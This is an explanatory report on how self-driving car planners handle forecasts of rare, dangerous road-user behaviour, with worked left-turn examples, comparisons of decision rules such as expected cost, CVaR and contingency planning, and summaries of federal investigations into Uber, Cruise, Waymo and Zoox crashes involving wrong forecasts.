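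In one of 100 test drives, the car came closer to a pedestrian than its safety distance, well within the 5 per cent allowed. This result is encouraging, but it does not directly test the guarantee, because the drives lasted 60 steps instead of 30 and the researchers made two practical changes that the proof does not cover. They used the smallest of several calculated radii, and they let the planner break the distance limit slightly when it could not otherwise find a path.

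The main assumption is that new scenes resemble the ones set aside. A radius calculated from scenes in one city may be too small in another where people drive differently. The proof also assumes that the self-driving car doesn't change how others behave, which is false when it merges or edges into a junction. Lindemann and colleagues point to a version of the method that tolerates small differences between old and new scenes, but someone must still decide how large a difference to allow.

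Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to all scenes taken together, not to each kind of scene separately. If drivers run a red light in 1 per cent of scenes, a 95 per cent circle could miss the driver in all of those scenes and still meet its guarantee.

### Why rare behaviour defeats the guarantees

A 95 per cent guarantee is far too weak for public roads. A guarantee that can fail once in 1,000 periods of 10 seconds allows a safety violation about every three hours. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* estimates that human drivers do better than 1 in 10 million, and sets a target of 1 in 100 million, or about one violation in 32 years of continuous driving. Conformal prediction would need about 100 million scenes just to get a finite radius at that failure rate.

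The researchers tested several common ways of modelling uncertainty on the highD recordings of German highways. They made the test easier by giving the models the lane each vehicle would end up in. Every test vehicle also had close matches in the training data, meaning vehicles in similar surroundings whose paths stayed within 2 feet of its own for the first 2 seconds. The forecasts had to hold for only 2 seconds, after which a real car would have planned again.

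Bell curves were reasonably accurate down to a failure rate of about 1 in 100, but highly inaccurate below that. Combining up to four of them did not help with rare events. Bell curves are inaccurate for these events because their width comes from ordinary driving and their height falls extremely fast away from the centre. Suppose 999 drivers in 1,000 stay close to the middle of their lane, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the other is distracted and wanders with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. About 1 driver in 3,000 will stray more than 1.5 metres from the middle. With a single bell curve of the same overall spread, the estimated chance would be less than 1 in a trillion.

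Widening the curve creates a different problem. In the highD data, a region of five standard deviations around a car extended into the lanes on both sides, leaving other cars almost no room to drive next to it.

Methods that assume no particular shape avoid this mistake but need examples of the rare events. Quantile regression, which learns a boundary that a chosen share of paths should stay inside, worked well for failure rates above 1 in 10 but became less reliable as the rate fell. The data it needed grew in proportion to the rarity of the event, and a lower bound on the data required suggests that no other method can do much better. Another method, which builds its regions from previously observed scenarios, reached failure rates no lower than about 1 in 10,000 with 40,000 examples of nearly identical situations.

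The target may be stricter than necessary. A driver who leaves the predicted region may not hit anyone, because the self-driving car can still brake and the other driver can still correct the mistake. The recordings also cover only highways. These points reduce the required accuracy by an unknown amount, but even a method that reaches 1 in 10,000 falls short of the target by a factor of 10,000.

Engineers normally reach very low failure rates by combining parts that are unlikely to fail at the same time. If a camera and a radar each miss an object once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. According to the study, this works for sensors but not for forecasts of human behaviour. Two forecasting models trained on the same recordings would probably both fail on a manoeuvre missing from those recordings, so adding the second would give little extra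 protection.

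## How planners can use forecasts of dangerous but plausible behaviour

Nobody can yet measure the probability of very rare driving behaviour, so a planner has to act on a rough estimate. The harm from a wrong estimate depends on how the planner chooses between plans. It may ignore unlikely futures, weight them by probability, or prepare for all of them equally.

### A left turn in front of a right-turn lane

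A self-driving car is about to turn left at a junction, in a country that drives on the right. An oncoming car is approaching in a lane marked for right turns only. If its driver turns right, the two cars will enter separate lanes of the same side road. Their paths will cross only if the driver goes straight on, as happened in a crash involving a Cruise robotaxi. The forecasting model assigns a probability $p$ to the driver going straight on.

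The planner can send the car across at once, wait for the other car to pass, or creep forward and decide a moment later. The table gives the penalty for each result in arbitrary units that combine delay, discomfort and damage.

| Plan | Other car turns right | Other car goes straight | Expected cost | At $p = 0.05$ | At $p = 0.002$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 1,000 | $1000p$ | 50 | 2 |
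| Creep | 4 | 12 | $4 + 8p$ | 4.4 | 4.02 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The cost of 12 for creeping assumes that the car can still stop short of the other car's path.

### Five ways to choose

Let $C(a, y)$ be the cost of plan $a$ if the other driver does $y$, and $P(y)$ the forecast probability of $y$. The simplest rule plans for the likeliest future alone:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a C(a, \hat y), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_y P(y)$$

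Under this rule the car goes, because the other driver will most likely turn right. It would still go if the other driver had a 49 per cent chance of continuing straight and crossing its path.

Minimising expected cost takes every future into account in proportion to its probability:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_y P(y)\, C(a, y)$$

The car creeps at $p = 0.05$ and goes at $p = 0.002$, with the switch at about $p = 0.004$. If the true probability is 0.05 but the model predicts 0.002, the planner calculates an expected cost of 2 for going when the true expected cost is 50. The cost assigned to a crash matters as much as the probability. In this example a crash costs only as much as 100 waits. If it cost 100,000 units, the car would go only when $p$ was below about 1 in 25,000.

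*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem of low estimates in a planner of this kind, built for joining a main road. Its learned model of other drivers was inaccurate close to a collision because the training data contained only collision-free driving, so the planner treated reckless moves as reasonable. The researchers added a penalty for any state in which the car behind was too close or closing too fast, whatever the model predicted, and report that this remedy was simple and effective. In the left-turn example, the equivalent would be a fixed penalty for crossing in front of a moving car.

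A planner can also put a cap $\delta$ on the probability of a collision and choose the plan with the least delay $D$ among those that remain:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a D(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{collision} \mid a) \le \delta$$

With a cap of 1 per cent, the car creeps at $p = 0.05$ and goes at $p = 0.002$. Even this cap would permit a crash in one of every 100 such turns. A cap of 5 per cent would let the car go at $p = 0.04$, where the expected loss from going is 40.

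Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. If a planner samples $M$ futures and sorts their costs from the highest, $C_{(1)}$, downwards,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(a) = \frac{1}{\lceil \alpha M \rceil} \sum_{m=1}^{\lceil \alpha M \rceil} C_{(m)}(a)$$

Suppose the planner samples 1,000 futures at $p = 0.05$ and averages over the worst 10 per cent. Of the 100 worst outcomes of going, 50 are crashes, so going scores 500. Creeping scores 8 and waiting scores 10, so the car creeps. As long as $p$ is below 10 per cent, this average in effect multiplies the probability of the danger by ten. This gives some protection against a model that underestimates that probability. At $p = 0.002$, for example, the car still creeps. But the choice of $\alpha$ can change the decision. If the planner averages over the worst 5 per cent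 at $p = 0.05$, the other driver goes straight in every outcome averaged, so creeping scores 12 and the car waits.

Several recent planners use CVaR. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) ranks an end-to-end system's candidate paths by their average outcome, their CVaR and how much the outcome varies between possible futures. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) applies CVaR to breaches of a safety limit, which penalises both their frequency and severity. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) warns that applying CVaR separately to each moment may underestimate the risk of a whole path when the costs at successive moments are strongly linked.

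The most cautious rule prepares for the worst future on a list $Y$:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \max_{y \in Y} C(a, y)$$

The car waits, because 10 is less than 12 or 1,000. The value of $p$ has no effect, but if the list omits the possibility that the other driver goes straight, the car goes. This can easily happen when the list consists of random samples from a forecasting model. Ten samples will miss a future with a 5 per cent probability about 60 per cent of the time, and one with a 0.2 per cent probability about 98 per cent of the time.

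| Rule | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.002$ |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest future | Go | Go |
| Expected cost | Creep | Go |
| Least delay, with a 1% collision cap | Creep | Go |
| CVaR, worst 10% | Creep | Creep |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Wait | Creep |
| Worst case | Wait | Wait |

### Plans that postpone the decision

Creeping does well under most of these rules because it lets the car put off committing itself. It is a contingency plan, with a shared first part and separate continuations depending on what others do. A planner that doesn't use contingency plans must find a single path that is acceptable in both futures, and in the example its only collision-free choice would be to wait.

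Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, write the problem as

$$\min_\tau \; J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b}) + \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda)\, J_{\text{conting}}(\tau_{t_b:T}, \lambda)$$

Here $\tau$ is the car's path, $\lambda$ is one of the things the other driver might do, and $t_b$ is the branching time, when the shared part of the path ends. Suppose the penalty is 3 for creeping forward, plus 1 for finishing the turn afterwards or 9 for stopping instead. At $p = 0.05$ the total is $3 + 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 9 = 4.4$, the same as in the table.

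RACP updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule as the self-driving car observes the other driver. Suppose that 10 per cent of drivers who turn right are still holding their speed at some point before the junction, compared with 90 per cent of those who go straight. If the oncoming car is holding its speed there, the probability that it will go straight rises from 5 to 32 per cent. If a model initially gave going straight a probability of zero, the update would not raise it, however fast the oncoming car approached.

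The planner also multiplies the probability of each possible collision by its severity and rejects paths on which this risk exceeds 5 per cent at any moment. In simulations, Mustafa and colleagues compared the planner with four others in 30 runs of an overtaking manoeuvre, and with three of those four in 100 runs at a T-junction with two other vehicles.

| Planner | Overtaking: time | Overtaking: smallest gap | Junction: distance covered | Junction: smallest gap |
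|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACP | 3.8 s | 0.61 m | 91.3 m | 1.58 m |
| Contingency plan without belief updates | 4.5 s | 0.84 m | 85.6 m | 1.94 m |
| Branch-MPC, an earlier branching planner | 4.7 s | 0.82 m | Not tested | Not tested |
| One plan for all forecast futures | Never finished | 1.20 m | 83.2 m | 2.08 m |
| Likeliest future only | 3.7 s | 0.48 m | 96.6 m | 1.06 m |

Only the planner that relied on the most likely future had collisions. Mustafa and colleagues give its collision rates as 2.74 per cent for overtaking and 3.94 per cent at the junction, though these cannot be simple percentages of the 30 overtaking runs and 100 junction runs. RACP had no collisions, but a planner that crashed in 3 per cent of junction runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 without a crash. RACP made its extra progress by delaying the decision to brake, so it also braked harder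 and stopped closer to other vehicles than the planner with one plan for all futures.

The branching time is an assumption about how soon the car will know what the other driver is doing. If it is too early, the planner relies on knowledge that the car won't have. In the junction tests, the planner could not find a path within its risk limit when the branching time was 2 seconds or less, so it took the least risky path available. If the branching time is as long as the whole plan, the advantage disappears because the plan no longer has a separate continuation for each future.

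The researchers assigned each simulated vehicle at the junction one of the manoeuvres on the planner's own list. The results therefore show how well RACP performs when it is uncertain which listed manoeuvre will happen, but not when a vehicle makes an unlisted one. Longer lists take more computation. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* that dense traffic usually forces planners to discard some branches and so risk discarding a critical one. Removing the least probable branches first would tend to remove rare dangers.

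In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, a branch's probability affects how much weight the planner gives to delay and comfort in that future, but the car must be able to stay safe in every branch the planner keeps. *CogDrive* (2025) similarly plans a short emergency path that must be safe for all the forecast modes, and a longer path for when it becomes clear which mode is happening. Assigning a low probability to a dangerous mode then does less harm, as long as the forecast includes that mode.

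### Keeping a way out

Fail-safe planning needs no probabilities. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a cycle that a car repeats as it drives:

1. Start with an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, that the software has already checked against everything other road users might do.
2. Plan the next stretch of the desired path.
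3. Look for a new emergency manoeuvre that the car could begin at the end of that stretch.
4. If one exists, drive the stretch and repeat the cycle.
5. If not, adjust the desired path and check again. If no adjustment works, carry out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous cycle.

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) combines a planner that uses probabilities with the requirement that the car never enter a stretch of road without a checked way of stopping. The planner uses the probabilities for ordinary driving, but the emergency manoeuvre must avoid every position that other vehicles could legally reach.

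A system that looks for an emergency manoeuvre only after choosing its path may have to abandon that path abruptly. *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) instead makes having an emergency manoeuvre available a condition of choosing the path, so the planner picks one from which the car can still stop.

In the left-turn example, a fail-safe planner could creep forward to the last point at which the car could stop short of the other car's path. It would reach the same decision whether $p$ was 5 or 0.2 per cent. But these methods, like set-based prediction, usually assume that other road users obey the law. If that includes obeying lane markings, the region that a car in a right-turn lane might occupy doesn't extend straight across the junction. The planner would then find an emergency manoeuvre that was safe against every lawful movement and let the car turn into the path of a driver who ignored the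 marking.

Zheng and colleagues add that when others break the rules, the emergency manoeuvre itself might cause a collision. A car that brakes hard in the middle of a junction may avoid the driver ahead but be hit by someone else.

### Road users the car cannot see

Forecasting models usually start with the vehicles the sensors have detected, but a competent driver also allows for someone hidden behind a bus or over the brow of a hill. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated a car driving at 14 m/s towards a crest, where its view ahead fell from 50 to 15 metres. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds can stop within 15 metres only if its speed is below about 11 m/s.

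They compared three versions of one planner. The version that considered only visible vehicles kept its speed and couldn't stop in time for a stationary car beyond the crest. Another added a safety filter, which checks the chosen path against possible hidden vehicles and overrides it if necessary. This version always avoided the crash, but it began emergency braking after about 2 seconds whether or not anything was there. If the road was clear, it then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The version with a contingency plan slowed gently in advance and never needed the filter.

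All three versions chose speeds to suit the expected case, in which no vehicle appears. Only the third also accounted for what the car would be able to see a few seconds later. The test is simple, with a single lane, perfect sensors and no steering. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method with real vehicles at junctions with blocked views. The method calculates where imaginary "phantom" vehicles could go, uses this to limit the car's speed, and plans an exploratory path and a fallback path together.

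A learned model can also forecast unseen vehicles. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-aware Motion Prediction with Unseen Vehicles for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to estimate the earliest time at which any vehicle, seen or unseen, would occupy each point around the car. If $E$ is the true time and $P$ the forecast, two parts of the training loss are

$$\gamma \sum_{x,y} \mathbb{1}\left[P(x,y) > E(x,y)\right] \; - \; \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)$$

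The left-hand sum counts the points where the forecast is too late, and its large weight $\gamma$ penalises these errors heavily. The right-hand sum rewards later times, which stops the network from predicting that every point will be occupied at once. The loss penalises late forecasts more than early ones because a late forecast may lead the car to hit another vehicle, while an early one may make it wait needlessly.

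Ren and colleagues found that the network's forecast was too late at 1.4 per cent of points on nuScenes recordings, compared with 8.9 per cent for Trajectron++. In scenes where an unseen vehicle later appeared, the network anticipated at least part of that vehicle's movement 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for Trajectron++. A forecast counted as successful if it covered more than 30 per cent of the area the vehicle occupied. With a threshold of 70 per cent, the figures fell to 19 and 3 per cent. Adding imaginary vehicles to Trajectron++ at random barely helped, so the network had learned something about where vehicles tend to emerge. The network also expected vehicles earlier than Trajectron++ did, but the study didn't test whether this made a planner too cautious.

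### Forecasts that search for danger

Models trained on ordinary traffic give rare dangers too little probability, so some researchers train or steer a model to produce them deliberately. Kedia, Dan and Choudhury (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning*, treat forecasting and planning as a game. The forecaster scores by finding futures in which the planner's path $\hat x$ turns out worse than the path $x$ that a skilled demonstrator took in the same scene, and the planner scores by closing the difference:

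$$\max_\theta \min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\left[c(\hat x, \hat y) - c(x, \hat y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P) \le \delta$$

Here $\hat y$ is the forecast of what others will do, $c$ is the cost, and $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the settings of the forecaster and planner. The KL divergence measures how much the forecasts $P_\theta$ differ from the recorded distribution $P$.

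Subtracting the demonstrator's cost keeps the forecast dangers relevant. Suppose the recorded demonstrators creep past right-turn lanes. A forecast that the oncoming car goes straight would cost a planner that goes 1,000 and a demonstrator 12, so the forecaster gains by producing it. The forecaster gains nothing by predicting something that would have hit them both. The demonstrator's caution therefore helps determine which dangers the planner learns to guard against, and these are close to the dangers a competent driver would be ready for.

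The limit $\delta$ controls how much the forecaster can raise a danger's probability. If drivers go straight from the right-turn lane in 0.2 per cent of recordings, a limit of 0.1 would let the forecaster raise this to about 4.6 per cent, enough to make creeping the best plan. If they never do so in the recordings, the forecaster must give it zero probability. In practice, Kedia and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty for giving recorded motion too little probability. This allows forecasts of unrecorded dangers but doesn't check that they are realistic.

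Kedia and colleagues tested the method on pedestrians rather than cars. In a crowd simulator, the planner trained this way collided less often than an ordinary planner when tested against both ordinary and adversarial forecasts. On real pedestrian recordings, average displacement error rose by about 5 per cent, a small drawback if the planner is safer. However, the results on those recordings varied more, and testing with people who suddenly change their goals while the robot is moving is left for later work. The forecaster also produces only one future per person, so a planner cannot weigh the danger against what will probably happen.

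Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, keep both kinds of forecast. They start with a diffusion model trained on ordinary traffic. To generate a danger, they steer each step of its refinement so that the nearest road user moves towards the path the car is considering. The model's own training pulls the forecast back towards realistic motion. The planner then minimises expected cost over a mixture:

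$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1 - w)\, p_{\text{normal}} + w\, p_{\text{adversarial}}$$

The researchers set $w$ to 0.8, so eight of every ten forecasts are adversarial. They tested the planner on pedestrians who run across the road or cross it at a slow walk, and on a driver who runs a red light. The table gives simulated driving scores out of 100. The overall score also includes pedestrian scenes with other traffic.

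| Rule | Running pedestrian | Slow pedestrian | Red-light runner | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 53.3 | 82.8 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
| Expected cost | 59.2 | 100 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| CVaR | 68.3 | 100 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 | 86.5 | 79.4 |
| No forecast collisions allowed | 74.4 | 92.8 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Collision cap of 10% | 71.3 | 100 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Mixture | 74.2 | 100 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

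The mixture did best overall, but the comparison doesn't show that its rule is better than the others, because every other planner had only the ordinary forecasts. A CVaR planner that also received the adversarial forecasts might have done as well, and Zhao and Soatto tried only one CVaR setting, a moderate one. The collision caps made almost no difference with the red-light runner. The researchers suggest that the plans the caps excluded already had too high an expected cost. The same happens in the left-turn example, where a 1 per cent cap has no effect because the expected-cost planner already rejects going at any probability above 0.4 per cent.

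### When caution causes harm

The worst-case planner did best with the running pedestrian and by far the worst with the slow one. In the slow-pedestrian scenes, the safe choice is to speed up slightly and pass before the pedestrian reaches the lane. A car that slows down instead arrives when the pedestrian is in front of it and may not have enough room to stop. Planning for a running pedestrian in these scenes created a danger that using the ordinary forecasts would have avoided.

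More often, too much caution stops the car from making progress, which robotics researchers call the frozen robot problem. In Mustafa and colleagues' tests, the planner with one plan for all futures never overtook for this reason. In the left-turn example, a worst-case planner would wait at all 1,000 turns even if only two of the oncoming drivers went straight.

Planners can include the risk that unnecessary braking poses to the vehicle behind in their cost function. Arbabi and colleagues, for instance, penalise any manoeuvre that makes another driver brake hard. A rule based only on the car's own worst-case collision with the vehicle in front leaves out the risk to the vehicle behind.

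Tests made up of dangerous scenes can hide unnecessary braking. Zhao and Soatto chose dangerous scenes because existing planners already scored between 91 and 92 on a standard set of mostly ordinary scenes, and they give no score for the mixture on that set. A car that gives generated dangers 80 per cent of the weight might brake for many pedestrians who are only standing at the kerb. The slow pedestrian scene is a useful check on this but covers only one type of situation. A planner's makers would also need to count how often the car brakes unnecessarily in everyday traffic.

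### Which dangers count, and how much

All these methods need some way to separate a plausible danger from an absurd one.

| Method | What makes a danger count | How much weight it gets |
|---|---|---|
| RACP | It is one of the forecast manoeuvres | Its probability, updated by observation |
| Fail-safe planning | It is physically possible and, usually, legal | None, because the car must be able to avoid all such dangers |
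| Ren and colleagues | It resembles places where vehicles emerged in recordings | None, but being late costs more than being early |
| Kedia and colleagues | It hurts the planner more than the demonstrator | Enough to replace the ordinary forecast |
| Zhao and Soatto | It brings someone close to the car's path, and the diffusion model can produce it | 80%, set by hand |

None of these methods involves asking people directly whether they would be ready for the danger, and each could fail to predict a driver who goes straight from the right-turn lane. RACP would miss this driver if nobody had listed the manoeuvre, and fail-safe planning would if its rules forbade the manoeuvre. The diffusion model could have difficulty producing such a path if its training data contained very few examples.

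Generated dangers can also be implausible in a way that is hard to see in a single forecast. Zhao and Soatto's software generates a new threat for each path the car considers, so the pedestrian heads left if the car plans to pass on the left and right if it plans to pass on the right. The pedestrian in effect knows the car's plan in advance and runs into its path. Tang and colleagues found the reverse fault, in which the same advance knowledge makes other drivers yield.

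The 80 per cent weight is the same for a child beside a ball and an adult waiting at a crossing, so it isn't an estimate of how often people behave dangerously. Zhao and Soatto tried other weights in the scenes with a single pedestrian. The score was 79.6 with no adversarial forecasts, 83.4 with a weight of 40 per cent, and 87.1 with either 60 or 80 per cent, but it dropped to 62.1 when all the forecasts were adversarial. The best weight would probably be lower in a test where fewer people did something dangerous.

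In the left-turn example, suppose the ordinary forecast gives a 0.2 per cent chance that the other driver goes straight, and the adversarial forecast always has the driver go straight. With a weight of 0.8 on the adversarial forecast, the planner acts as if the chance were 80 per cent. The cost of creeping is then 10.4, slightly more than the cost of waiting, so the car waits. With a weight of 0.05, the chance is about 5 per cent, and the car creeps.

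A developer could instead set a separate weight for each kind of danger, starting with competent drivers' rough estimates and correcting them with recordings, which in this case would be of right-turn lanes. None of these studies tests this approach.

The car could choose well here without a precise estimate. Creeping is the best plan for any probability between 0.4 and 75 per cent, so the planner would make the same decision whether drivers guessed 2 per cent or 20. But this tolerance depends on being able to postpone the choice without losing much. If the car could only go or wait, the decision would change at 1 per cent, and an error of a few percentage points could send it into the other car's path.

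## Recalls and crash investigations that involved wrong forecasts

Documents published by two federal agencies describe a wrong forecast in at least six collisions that self-driving cars had in the United States between 2018 and 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and receives a report from any company that recalls a vehicle or its software. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report.

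### Uber, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s) with an operator behind the wheel. She was crossing from the left at a spot with no crosswalk.

The NTSB reconstructed the software's forecasts from the car's data. The software first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then forecast a path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along a lane. It gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it assumed that "other" objects would stay still. Each time an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

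| Time before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternates between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Continues along the lane to the SUV's left |
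| 1.5 s | Other | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

A driver who saw the woman would have expected her to keep walking. She covered roughly 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace, so even a straight-line extension of her motion would have predicted that she would enter the SUV's path. The software could forecast a crossing from a pedestrian's speed only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

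The missing goal reflected an assumption that pedestrians behave as they should. But Uber's operators told NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

A correct forecast as late as 2.5 seconds before impact might have prevented the crash. The SUV was then about 46 metres from the point of collision. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any computing delay. The software first forecast a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to reach full braking.

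The software then delayed braking for another second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, but here it left the car less time to slow down. When the second was over, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it planned only a gentle slowdown.

NTSB named the operator, who had been looking down at a phone, as the probable cause rather than the forecast, and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors. Besides a better forecast, Volvo's own emergency braking could have helped, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and found that with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

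After the crash, Uber changed the software to forecast that pedestrians might cross the road anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. The company also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in each test car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software forecast the woman's path 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

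### Cruise, 2023: the back half of a bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, the robotaxi company backed by General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had front and rear sections joined by a flexible connection. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled away from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. Cruise's software calculated that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

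Any driver behind the bus would have seen the rear section slowing and known that the front must be slowing too. The forecast was plainly inconsistent with human knowledge because it contradicted something already visible. A following-distance rule such as RSS would have avoided the mistake by using the measured speed of the rear section and leaving room for hard braking, whatever the front section seemed to be doing.

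Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release ten weeks earlier. The company updated all 300 affected systems within two days of the crash and told NHTSA that the fault had caused no other collisions. The case shows why a forecasting model needs retesting after every change, including on situations an earlier version handled well.

### Waymo, 2023: a pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

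Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle and does not track behind the tow truck. The report does not include the forecast. The software may have expected the towed pickup to move in the direction it was pointing, or to swing in behind the tow truck. Few drivers would ever have seen a vehicle towed like this, but after watching it for a few seconds they would expect it to keep moving that way, partly blocking the lane.

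Two Waymo cars hit the same odd vehicle within minutes of each other, although Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare. Human drivers will react to such a vehicle in different ways, and most will probably avoid it, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake until the company changes the software. Waymo began installing an update nine days after the crashes and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 driving systems.

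### Cruise, 2022: a speeding car in a right-turn lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software forecast that this car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard and stopped partway through its turn. The other car went straight instead and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

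In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise describes the crash as the only such event in over 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. A single event gives only a rough idea of the crash rate, which could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 5 million. Drivers who ignore the lane marking are probably much more common than these crashes, because in many turns nobody would have been in the right-turn lane, and in others a driver who went straight on would have passed safely.

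Drivers in a right-turn lane nearly always turn right, so the forecast matched usual behaviour. But the other car's speed was evidence against it. With a tyre grip of 0.7, as in the tests on bent roads, a car at 40 mph cannot follow a curve with a radius of less than about 47 metres. Most right turns at city junctions are far tighter, so the driver would have had to brake firmly first. Cruise does not give the distance between the cars, so there may still have been room to brake when the software made its forecast. A competent driver might have expected the right turn at first and begun to doubt it as the other car kept its speed.

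Cruise stopped its cars from making such turns and reduced the area they drove in until it updated the 80 affected systems on 6 July. It told NHTSA that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. The police found the other driver most at fault.

### Zoox, 2025: a car edging out of a driveway

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox hit a passenger car in Las Vegas. The car had approached the robotaxi's lane from the side. According to Zoox's account, reported by Shepardson for Reuters, the robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the car would keep going. The car instead stopped to give way and stayed in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. Nobody was injured.

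In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blames an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle creeping out of a driveway would enter the robotaxi's lane. Zoox found that the problem arose only above 40 mph but does not explain why. Stopping distance is a likely reason. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 mph and 23 metres from 40 mph, so a faster car has less chance to recover from a bad plan.

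Zoox paused all driverless driving, then resumed it only in areas with speeds below 40 mph. It updated the software on 16 and 17 April and filed a recall covering 270 vehicles on 1 May.

The company wrote in its recall report that the other car "incrementally encroaches" and then halts, but in a post quoted by Quartz it described the car as "quickly approaching" the lane. Most drivers would have thought a creeping car quite likely to stop, but many would have expected a fast-moving one to pull out, in which case the forecast would look much more reasonable. Nobody can determine how human-consistent the forecast was without the car's speed and position.

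### What the Cruise and Zoox crashes have in common

| | Cruise, 2022 | Zoox, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Oncoming car turns right into the Cruise car's path | Car from a driveway enters the robotaxi's lane |
| What the other driver did | Went straight on from a right-turn lane | Stopped and gave way |
| Did this break custom? | Yes | No |
| Response to the forecast | Braked hard and stopped in the junction | Slowed and steered right, then braked hard |
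| Time from crash to software update | 33 days | 8 to 9 days |

Cruise's software failed when a driver didn't follow the lane marking, as drivers normally would. Zoox's software expected a driver to pull out in front of fast traffic, but the driver waited, which is the normal thing to do. If a panel of drivers were asked what each vehicle would probably do next, they would therefore accept Cruise's forecast. They would question Zoox's if the car really was creeping. To find fault with both forecasts, the panel would also have to say what else a careful driver should be ready for.

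The two crashes are more alike than this contrast suggests. The Cruise car also braked for a threat that never came, since the other car did not turn right. Missed dangers and false threats can result from the same mistake, because a model that gives one future too much probability must give the others too little. The underestimated future was a car going straight in the Cruise case and a car standing still at the edge of the lane in the Zoox case.

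Both forecasts belonged among the models' predictions, because drivers do turn right from right-turn lanes and do pull out of driveways without looking, and a competent driver would be ready for either. At least in Zoox's case, though, the model assigned too much confidence to its forecast.

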